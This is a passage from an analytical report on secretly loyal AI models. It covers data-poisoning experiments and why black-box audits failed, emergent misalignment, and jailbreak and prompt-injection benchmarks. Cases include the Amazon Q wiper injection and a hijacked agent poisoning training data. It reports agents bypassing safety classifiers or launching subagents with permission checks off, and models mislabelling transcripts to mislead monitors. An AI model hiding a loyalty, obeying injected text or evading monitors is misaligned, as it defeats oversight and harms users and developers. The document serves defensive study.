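The attacker must also confine the behaviour to its intended context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested each model under other prompts. A habit tended to spread to those prompts if it was learned under a persona close to the model's usual assistant persona, and to stay confined to its own prompt if the persona was more unusual. The correlation between a persona's distance from the usual one and how narrowly the habit was confined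 was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another.

If loyalties follow the same pattern, an attacker should find it fairly easy to contain a password-triggered loyalty by attaching it to an unusual context. A standing loyalty has to change the ordinary assistant, so any side effects would appear in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training of the ordinary assistant made later habits spread further. An attacker who doesn't know what else a developer has trained into the model therefore can't be sure where a planted behaviour will appear.

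### A narrow loyalty, measured

Of the researchers discussed here, Lamerton and Roger came closest to planting a loyalty. Their models urge users with extreme views to act for one particular politician. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that the loyalty appeared in 70.0% of 200 suitable conversations for the models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and in 69.5% for the one with 7 billion. When a conversation involved the right politician but didn't meet the rest of the condition, the models still showed the loyalty 1.5% to 2.5% of the time. Their answers to everyday requests hardly changed.

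An AI judge counted the cases. Its verdicts matched a human's in 45 of 50 conversations, and in the other five it wrongly flagged a loyalty, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

For comparison, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. It worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took a file of about 60,000 conversations and appeared only 70% of the time. This is the most direct evidence for Kwon's view that loyalties need more data, but it compares only two behaviours. A milder loyalty might need less data, because the loyal models had to give openly dangerous encouragement, which their safety training discourages, and had to learn when to hold back.

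The team also mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, so that poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations, differences that could easily be due to chance. Poisoned examples came up about 48,000 times in each model's training. So mixing in clean data did not prevent the loyalty, but the experiment does not show whether a few hundred poisoned examples could have planted it.

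Lamerton and Roger tested five audit methods for getting a model to reveal its loyalty, including asking it directly, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They also varied how much the auditors knew. Each figure below is the share of 150 responses that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
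|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the politician and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the politician helped more than knowing the condition. Without both pieces of information, the best result came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model plain questions, where 5 of 30 answers revealed the loyalty. The models trained on diluted poisoned data were even harder to catch.

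The researchers also used Petri, a program in which one AI model interrogates another. With full information, Petri brought out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations with each of the three models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had made it loyal, because it already went along with extreme requests. With less information, Petri could not reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones. One reason may be that the loyalty, as the auditors' instructions describe it, waits for evidence that the user is not a researcher running a test.

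An auditor who knows neither the politician nor the condition could try every combination. Testing 50 politicians under 40 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pairing, would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search prohibitively expensive. A large developer could probably afford it, but might have more trouble thinking of the right condition to test.

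Screening the data for poison before training was more effective. The researchers asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data. At the highest dilution tested, 3.125% poison, one of the three conversations it rated 5 was poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 12.5%, five of seven. Finding one poisoned conversation may be enough to start an investigation that uncovers the rest.

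These numbers are small, but they allow a rough estimate. A sample with 12.5% poison should contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of them. In every sample it also gave that rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2%. If a developer had a million conversations, 100 of them poisoned, the monitor would at the same rates flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones, and the developer would need a better way to separate them.

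The poisoned conversations were also easy for the monitor to detect, because they openly encouraged extremism. Data in the style of *Phantom Transfer* might get past it completely. The conference abstract concludes that defenders will probably need both data monitoring and audits of the model's internals.

Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty after the models' other training, so no later stage could weaken it. The experiment did not require the models to plan or to find a new way of helping the politician.

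### When the planted goal comes out wrong

A model can learn something that fits its training examples but differs from what the trainer intended. This is called misgeneralization. AI developers have struggled with it for years, and attackers face it too.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which CrowdStrike suggested as a possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. Betley and another group of colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to give users insecure code without warning became hostile to humans. This did not happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The models had apparently learned more about the kind of assistant that would secretly write insecure code than about code itself.

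An attacker could run into the same thing. Suppose someone trains a purchasing assistant to hide cheap offers made by a shipping firm's rivals. The assistant might become loyal to the firm, or it might start deceiving its users about everything, which they would soon notice.

Sturgeon and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in three models. After the training, 6% to 12.6% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none before. The change was also deeper than role-play. In Llama 3.3 70B, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true on a probe's scale, compared with 0.05 for the outdated beliefs of a historical persona. So the unintended effects of an attacker's training might change a model more thoroughly than the intended ones.

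It remains unclear how stable the change is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then realign them. An attacker might be able to correct an unwanted side effect this way, but the developer's later training might also bring the side effect back.

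So far, misgeneralization has not stopped researchers from planting narrow loyalties. It did occur in the model trained without examples of when to hold back, which misfired in 39 of 100 conversations with extreme users who wanted to act *against* the politician it was supposed to serve. Lamerton and Roger think it had learned to respond to extreme talk about him, whichever side the user was on. They found the mistake by testing for it. That would be harder with a standing loyalty, because a model that serves its principal and one that only pretends to until it has more power might behave identically in every test.

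To install a goal, the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, which the leading companies have not solved with far more staff and much better access. This is an obstacle to the most ambitious attacks, but it will shrink if alignment research succeeds, since attackers can use published methods too.

It also offers limited protection, because an attack that fails to install the intended loyalty can still leave the model dangerous. A model that has learned to hide its goals and resist correction could keep those habits and use them to pursue some other goal.

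Let s be the chance that a loyalty takes hold as intended, and m the chance that a failed attempt leaves a dangerous goal of some other kind. The chance that an attempt produces a dangerous model is

s + (1 − s) × m

If m is 0.5, cutting s from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the total only from 0.9 to 0.6. These numbers are invented. m is probably tiny for a simple bias, but it might not be for a capable model that somebody has trained to scheme.

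The difficulty of planting a goal therefore protects other people mainly if it discourages attackers from trying. A cautious government might not stake its survival on a loyalty it couldn't verify. But someone who badly wanted to rule a country, and saw no other way to do it, might accept a small chance of success and a large chance of losing control of the AI.

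## Jailbreaks and injected instructions: turning a trusted AI without retraining it

An attacker who cannot plant a goal in a model's weights may still be able to redirect the model with jailbreaks or prompt injections, which work through text and need no access to training. The attacker can state the goal in plain language, which avoids much of the risk that the model learns a different goal from the one intended. The effect usually ends with the conversation or task, but it can last longer if the text is stored somewhere the system keeps rereading.

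### How text redirects an unaltered model

At each step a model computes

P(next token | context, W)

where W stands for its weights and the context is all the text in front of it. Data poisoning changes W, while a hijack changes the context. That can be enough to change a model's behaviour drastically, as Berczi and colleagues showed with their harmless facts about Hitler.

Refusals also depend on context. Safety training makes a refusal very likely in the situations it covers, and a jailbreak puts the request in a situation where a refusal is less likely. The attacker doesn't have to understand why a particular wording works, because software can try thousands of them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, doing this to a system that at first declined a dangerous request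 but eventually answered it.

Prompt injection works because a language model has no firm barrier between instructions and data. In ordinary software, a programmer can mark a customer's name as data so the program never runs it as a command. A model has only a trained tendency to follow instructions from its user and not from the pages it reads, and a cleverly written page can sometimes overcome that tendency.

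Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. The user only wants a summary of their inbox, but the agent reads the request and forwards the messages as well. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them.

In a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. An attacker who injects instructions may also need a jailbreak if the model would refuse those instructions even from its user.

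### Hijacks and planted loyalties compared

| | Planted loyalty | Jailbreak | Injected instruction | Altered system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Training data or weights | An ordinary account | Any page, email or file the agent will read | The operator's code or settings |
| **Duration** | Until later training removes it or the model retires | One conversation | One task, unless the agent saves it | Until the operator corrects it |
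| **Reach** | Every copy of the model | The attacker's own conversation | Every agent that reads the text and obeys it | Every conversation in that product |
| **Traces** | Nothing readable in the weights, perhaps some poisoned data | The conversation, if the company keeps it | The text itself and the agent's logs | A readable line, and perhaps a record of who added it |

A hotel chain that wanted travel assistants to favour it could hide an instruction on its booking page today. It could test the wording first on the public versions of the models, and rewrite it whenever it stopped working. But the instruction would affect only assistants that visited the page, and anyone who looked at the page's code could read it. A planted loyalty would take much more work and might fail, but it would reach travellers whose assistants had never visited the chain's website.

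### How well current models resist

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that UK AISI had jailbroken every leading model it had tested by late 2025. Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he defines as those that can get a model's help through a harmful process with many steps, rather than a single bad answer. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement between model generations at roughly 40-fold.

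Davies found that a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097), so he credits the gains in resistance to deliberate work on defences. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break.

Testers have kept finding jailbreaks. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent. The Star reports that jailbreaking OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently the same model, took about six hours.

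OpenAI's later models are more resistant to jailbreaks. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers to catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. A jailbreak that takes several hours of expert work will put off most casual users, but a foreign intelligence service can easily spare the time.

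The most detailed figures on prompt injection are for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It selected 1,804 of their attacks that worked well across different models and turned them into a benchmark with 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The comparison is a little rough because the models did not all have the same protections.

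Testing with a fixed set of attacks makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attack software that learns from its failed attempts. The table shows how Fable 5.1 did with and without extra safeguards against injection. The browsing test used attacks that people had written against an older model and had not adapted to Fable 5.1.

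| Agent's work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | With safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.6% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

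The coding figures are probably worse than a company would see in practice. The attacking software had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and nobody stopped it after its first hundred failures. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what an agent will be working on.

In that test, the stronger attacker succeeded only against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic's software switches to when a classifier suspects that a request involves dangerous hacking. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against hacking had thus exposed the system to hijacking, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

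Systems that combine several models may have the same weakness. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, can work as a coding subagent, a helper that takes tasks from another model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers but resisted less well than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker might get an instruction past the helper and into the report it sends back to the other model.

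Models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan test worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

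In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If these are the same 14 scenarios that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1, the number in which the attacker succeeded fell from 11 to 2 in seven months.

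### When a hijack amounts to a loyalty

A secret loyalty is a disposition in an AI system, and a system includes more than its weights. Suppose a travel assistant reads a hotel chain's hidden instruction, recommends the chain once and keeps no record of the instruction. That is a hijack, and calling it a loyalty would stretch the word. But if the instruction also gets the assistant to save a note that its user prefers the chain, the assistant will read the note before every future trip. It now has a lasting tendency to favour the chain, planted on purpose and without the user's knowledge. That tendency meets the definition of a secret loyalty even though the weights haven't changed.

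Such a loyalty is fairly easy to remove by deleting the note, but it may be harder to find because it looks like any other preference the assistant has recorded. Replacing the model with a newer one wouldn't necessarily help, since the new model might inherit the notes.

An altered system prompt reaches every conversation in a product. Shared files can affect a group of agents in the same way. If a team of coding agents consults one document on how to run a project, an instruction in that document reaches all of them, including agents that join later.

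A hijack could also spread by itself if the instruction tells each agent to include it in messages to others. Suppose a hijacked agent sends the instruction to c other agents, and each obeys it and passes it on with probability p. The average number of new hijacks per hijacked agent is then

R = c × p

The hijack tends to die out if R is below 1 and to grow if R is above 1. For an agent that writes to 20 others, R is 1 when p is 5%. If p were 1%, R would be 0.2. If p were 12.8%, the rate at which the stronger attacker beat Fable 5.1's safeguards in coding, R would be about 2.6.

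These figures only illustrate the calculation, because the tests did not require agents to pass anything on. The real p could be lower for that reason, or higher because an agent may be more likely to follow a message from another agent than text on a web page. If the agents are copies of one model, they will tend to follow the same injected instructions, so an instruction that works on one might work on most of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of Fable 5.1's behaviour had fairly limited coverage of situations with several agents.

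An injected instruction must serve somebody in particular to count as a secret loyalty, no matter how long it lasts or how far it spreads. The two best-known real cases of altered instructions do not clearly meet that condition.

In July 2025 somebody added malicious instructions to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a credential in the company's build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used it to put code into the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

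The added text was a prompt injection meant to make the assistant wipe data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the release to July 17 and reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension, a figure that covers every version. According to AWS, a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. Amazon withdrew the version and replaced the credential.

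Nobody has publicly established who did it, and Amazon's notice refers only to a "threat actor". Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change on July 13 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that the injection was meant as a warning about Amazon's poor security.

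Wiping data would not have advanced any particular actor's interests, so this was attempted sabotage (or a demonstration of it), not a secret loyalty. But the attacker could have used the same access for something less noticeable, such as an instruction to prefer one supplier's software. That instruction would have met the definition, and it would have reached programmers through an official update.

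In May 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt led it to bring up "white genocide" in public replies. xAI blamed an unnamed employee. The company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have for this, and they do not know whether the employee was acting for anyone else. Unlike the change to Amazon Q, this one was made by an insider, according to xAI, and it affected what the product told the public.

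Users noticed because Grok kept raising the subject in conversations about other things. A prompt that only affected answers about one company or politician would have attracted less attention. The line protecting Musk and Trump that February was narrow in this way, and it was closer to a loyalty.

### Using a hijacked model to plant a loyalty

An hour-long hijack of one AI could plant a loyalty in a later model that lasts for years. For example, an AI company might use agents to prepare training data for its next model, and one of them might read an attacker's instruction in a piece of outside software. The agent follows the instruction and adds examples that teach the loyalty, and the next model trains on them. The attacker can then delete the original instruction, because the loyalty is now in the model's weights.

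Forethought treats universal jailbreaks that get past a company's classifiers as part of the same threat as a password that removes safeguards. In its example, an insider uses the unrestricted model to hack the company's systems and insert unrecorded training data. An insider may not need a jailbreak if they can use a model without harmlessness training, such as the versions Anthropic keeps for testing.

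An outsider would have a harder time. The instruction has to reach an agent that can change training data, and it has to get past whatever is monitoring that agent. The poisoned examples must then produce the intended loyalty, which is difficult for the same reasons that planting any goal is. But unlike somebody posting web pages, a hijacked agent might be able to look up what the company's filters search for, write examples that avoid them, and test the results on a half-trained copy of the model.

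None of the experiments above tested this scenario, but Anthropic saw some relevant behaviour in its own use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents with their permission checks switched off. Each time, the model was trying to finish its user's task, and Anthropic's monitoring caught the behaviour.

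Monitoring catches some agents that get around controls, but Anthropic can't count the cases that monitoring missed, and a hijacked agent would have more reason to hide its actions. Mythos 5.1 is also somewhat more likely than the earlier Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify, which could help an attacker who poses as the head of research in injected text.

### Whether patches are enough

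One objection is that jailbreaks are much easier to deal with than planted loyalties because people notice them and developers fix them, and there is good evidence for this. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and that Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI and changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response.

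Some claimed jailbreaks also turn out to be harmless. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic investigated one researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

But these are the attacks that somebody reported. A foreign intelligence service, unlike most researchers and hobbyists, does not want people to hear about its jailbreaks. Patches also deal mainly with known techniques, and testers keep finding new ones. Amazon publicly acknowledged the altered version of Amazon Q six days after its release, and the injection failed because of a mistake in its code.

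A patch also doesn't undo what a hijacked agent has already done. Suppose attackers get 10,000 injected instructions in front of a company's agents in a year, and 0.1% of them work, as in the Gray Swan benchmark. On average, ten succeed. If people check the agents' work and catch nine out of ten bad results, one gets through instead of ten. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup. But if one of the ten changed the training data for the company's next model, patching the flaw a week later would leave the poisoned examples in place.

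## Delegated trust: why hidden loyalties grow more dangerous as checking stops

Hijacks and planted loyalties do less harm when someone checks an AI's work. But checking takes time, and people mostly use AI to save time. As models get better, people check them less, so a hidden loyalty can do more damage.

### From checked drafts to full deference

Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act without a human checking each result, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a ministry uses AI to answer letters from the public. At first an official reads every draft before it goes out. Later the official reads one in fifty, then only those that another AI flags. Eventually the AI might also decide which complaints deserve an investigation, and the ministry might no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it.

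Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar range for far more capable AI in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. At one end is control, where developers assume the AI is scheming against them as cleverly as it can and rely only on safeguards that would work even then. At the other end is full deference, where developers trust the AI with everything and would be in trouble if it were trying to gain power for itself. Both trust and the loss of control can increase gradually.

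Greenblatt expects people to defer to AI on some tasks well before they defer on all of them. A company might accept an AI's judgment on research that is hard to check while its staff still make strategic decisions. It might also accept the AI's conclusions but restrict what the AI can do while reaching them.

Full deference, in his sense, means that AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, handle outside threats, and make the strategic choices. He thinks rushing into this carries huge risks, and he would much rather have more time. But he thinks that avoiding deference will become uncompetitive, and that control will stop working once AIs are capable enough.

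*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Sheridan's older theory of supervisory control, which covers people who watch a machine run a process they used to operate themselves. The theory was built for physical systems with a clear ground truth, where a supervisor can compare the machine's behaviour with something like a temperature reading, but policy advice has no such reading. Theories of management assume instead that a boss can find out what a subordinate has understood by talking to them. That works badly with a secretly loyal AI, because it could give all the right answers and still hide its loyalty.

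### How much people delegate already

AI companies have probably delegated the most to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing them a growing share of AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the leading developers have published about this delegation and divides it into work, review and decisions.

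AI now does most of the work. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

People review very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

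These figures understate human oversight because they count only safety reviews, not engineers reading code before accepting it. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform. But ordinary code review is under strain too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the bottleneck at the company. Pistillo and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company in a race has an obvious reason to reduce that wait.

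Decision-making is the part of AI research that people have delegated least. They still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Even so, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results. The companies expect AI to be developing its successors without people sometime in 2027 or 2028.

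Outside the AI companies, there is good evidence that people use AI but much less evidence of how often they check its work. The Next Web reports that Claude Code alone made 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Banerjee and Aarne report that US federal employees use AI widely, and that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, for uses that included intelligence analysis, logistics and strategic planning. These figures don't distinguish an analyst who uses AI to tidy up paragraphs from one who forwards its assessments unread.

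Militaries have been more cautious with weapons. In 2025, Forethought wrote that military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

Personal agents act for individuals, often with no one else watching. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as transferring the authority to carry out a task, and notes that older automated assistants could take only a fixed set of actions, while agents accept open-ended tasks. The study looks for ways to let users oversee an agent without supervising it constantly. Users want this because constant supervision takes up the time an agent is meant to save them.

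### A hope that depends on honest AIs

Greenblatt thinks the first AIs people defer to need not be perfect. If they are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make the next AIs better on all three counts, and those will do the same for their successors. He calls this starting region the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the AIs start well, he tentatively gives them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even if they are only about a month ahead of less careful rivals.

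To get this far, Greenblatt mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, data poisoning and hijacking. He states this assumption openly and explains that any of these problems could make tests of an AI's behaviour very misleading. Preventing them is the first step in his strategy. He also considers a hijack that happens after testing and spreads from one AI to another.

Suppose that step fails and nobody notices. The developers would choose which AI to defer to partly by how well it did in tests, and a secretly loyal AI could do as well as an honest one and might also be excellent at the job. Greenblatt wants the AIs to stay obedient to some group of humans and to strengthen that obedience in each generation. An attacker would only have to change which humans they obey. The AIs could then prevent disasters, improve their successors and give sensible advice while passing on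 the wrong loyalty, so the plan would appear to be working.

The 90% figure therefore applies only if the start is good. If there were, to invent a number, a 20% chance of an undetected loyalty, and such a loyalty always ruined the outcome, the overall chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the true chance of an undetected loyalty.

### The argument in five premises

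The case that delegation makes hidden loyalties more dangerous does not depend on full deference. It rests on five premises:

1. Tests predict a model's later behaviour only if the model is not hiding anything.
2. An adversary can make a model hide something.
3. Delegation removes the checks that would reveal it.
4. Many posts share one model.
5. Some of the resulting losses cannot be undone.

If all five are true, an organisation that delegates more because its AI has tested well is taking a bigger risk than the tests suggest.

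### What a passed test is worth

A test is useful to the extent that honest and disloyal models get different results. Let π be the chance that a model has a hidden loyalty before anyone tests it, a the chance that a loyal model passes, and b the chance that an honest one does. After a pass, the chance of a loyalty is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and honest models pass a test for loyalties 95% of the time. If models with a hidden loyalty pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a loyalty to about 0.1%. If they pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 0.95%, so passing is almost no evidence that the model is honest.

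Some tests do seem to be this weak. Pistillo and colleagues mention "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the models the company releases.

Months of good work for thousands of customers can be better evidence of a model's trustworthiness than any test, if a secret loyalty would show in everyday work, for example by favouring one supplier. That record is weaker evidence against a loyalty that stays hidden at first. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects that a secretly loyal AI's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time, until it has enough influence to act. A long clean record would then be what its principal wanted, because it leads people to give the model more to do.

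### Whether an adversary can make a model hide something

Experiments have already shown that models with backdoors, or with the narrow loyalties in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, can pass tests. Hijacking is a simpler case, because if the attacker's text arrives after the tests, the model has no hidden loyalty for them to detect.

The best objection is that nobody has yet shown that an attacker can plant a standing loyalty. This makes the most catastrophic versions of the argument speculative, but it does much less to reduce the risk to a bank whose coding agent has a backdoor.

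An outsider also has to get the behaviour into a model that people trust with something important, so it is easier to show that this could happen than that it will. For the argument to hold, the chance only has to be too large to ignore, given what depends on the model.

### Fewer checks

Suppose reviewers look at a fraction q of an AI's actions and recognise a fraction d of the harmful ones they look at. If the AI commits k harmful acts, and each has the same independent chance of being caught, the chance that all of them escape is

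(1 − qd)ᵏ

The chance that *all* the harmful acts escape detection matters because discovering one can start an investigation that exposes the rest. The table calculates this chance for ten acts, using illustrative inputs.

| Reviewer | Share of actions reviewed (q) | Share of reviewed harmful acts recognised (d) | Chance that all ten escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| People | 2% | 60% | 89% |
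| An honest AI | 100% | 60% | 0.01% |
| An AI with the same loyalty | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The reviewers in the first two rows are equally good at their job, but those in the second see less of the work, so a loyalty that they would almost certainly have found in the first row will probably stay hidden.

The third row gives the obvious objection to this premise, which is that delegation can add checks as well as remove them. An AI can read everything, which no human team could. Monitoring software also selects what people look at, and 50 well-chosen transcripts may be far more useful than 50 random ones. An organisation that replaced tired officials with an honest AI reviewer might well become safer.

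But the organisation now has to trust the reviewer, and the fourth row shows what happens if that trust is misplaced. The reviewer and the agent are often versions of the same model, so an attacker who has corrupted one may have corrupted both. Pistillo and colleagues warn that, even without an attacker, monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in which leading models, acting as agents, secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and nobody had planted a loyalty, but a corrupted reviewer would have to do the same kind of mislabelling.

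Human reviewers may also recognise less than 60%, particularly when an AI has already given its opinion. In a study described in The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the aid. In another study, a false asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as it influenced students'. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the features of the house.

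Pistillo and colleagues report a recent experiment that comes closer to secret loyalties. People made decisions with the help of an AI agent that had secret orders to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues give no comparison with people who had no agent, so it's unclear how often people would have chosen it anyway.

Asking people to approve more things does not necessarily help. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. The paper also warns against involving an expert who has no real control and is there mainly to take the blame. A company with this kind of oversight would nominally have a q of 100%, but its d might be close to zero.

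Nobody has published a good measurement of d for the people who review AI agents at the leading companies. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

The formula also favours the defender by assuming that each review succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that reviewers can recognise a certain kind of sabotage, and that if they can't, they will miss it all ten times. With half of the actions under review, the chance that everything escapes is then about 40% instead of 3%. With 2% under review, it remains 89%, because so few actions are checked at all.

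### One model in many posts

Imagine five officials whose agreement is needed to launch a military operation. For illustration, suppose an adversary has a 1% chance of corrupting each of them, independently of the others. The chance that all five are corrupt is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that copies of one AI model fill all five posts, and that the adversary has a 1% chance of corrupting the model. The chance that all five are corrupt is 1%, which is a hundred million times higher.

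The one-in-ten-billion figure is far too low for any actual government because people are not this independent. The five officials may have gone to the same academy, belong to the same party or fear the same blackmailer. But bribing a second official takes more work and creates another person who might talk. Corrupting a model corrupts every copy with no extra work, and no copy will refuse on moral grounds while the others comply.

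The chance that at least one of the five human officials is corrupt is about 4.9%, compared with 1% for the shared model. Sharing a model is therefore safer against a spy who needs only one source, but it helps a conspirator who needs everyone's agreement. The danger depends on how many posts an attacker must control, and it is greatest for institutions that split power among several people to prevent its abuse.

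Defenders could also guard one model far better than they could guard thousands of employees. But to make the model as safe as the five independent officials, they would have to cut the chance that it is corrupted to one in ten billion, even as it became the most attractive target in the country.

An organisation could make its checks more independent by using models from several developers. Banerjee argues that an attacker is unlikely to compromise all of them, but he also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. Its customers would then have no equally capable model to check its answers against.

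### Losses that cannot be undone

If people could reverse everything an AI did, they would lose only the time before they found a hidden loyalty and the effort of cleaning up after it. Delegation lengthens that time. In the model above, an AI commits an average of 1/(qd) harmful acts up to and including the first one that people catch, which is about 3 when they review half of its actions and 83 when they review 2%. At one harmful act a day, discovery would take about twelve weeks instead of three days.

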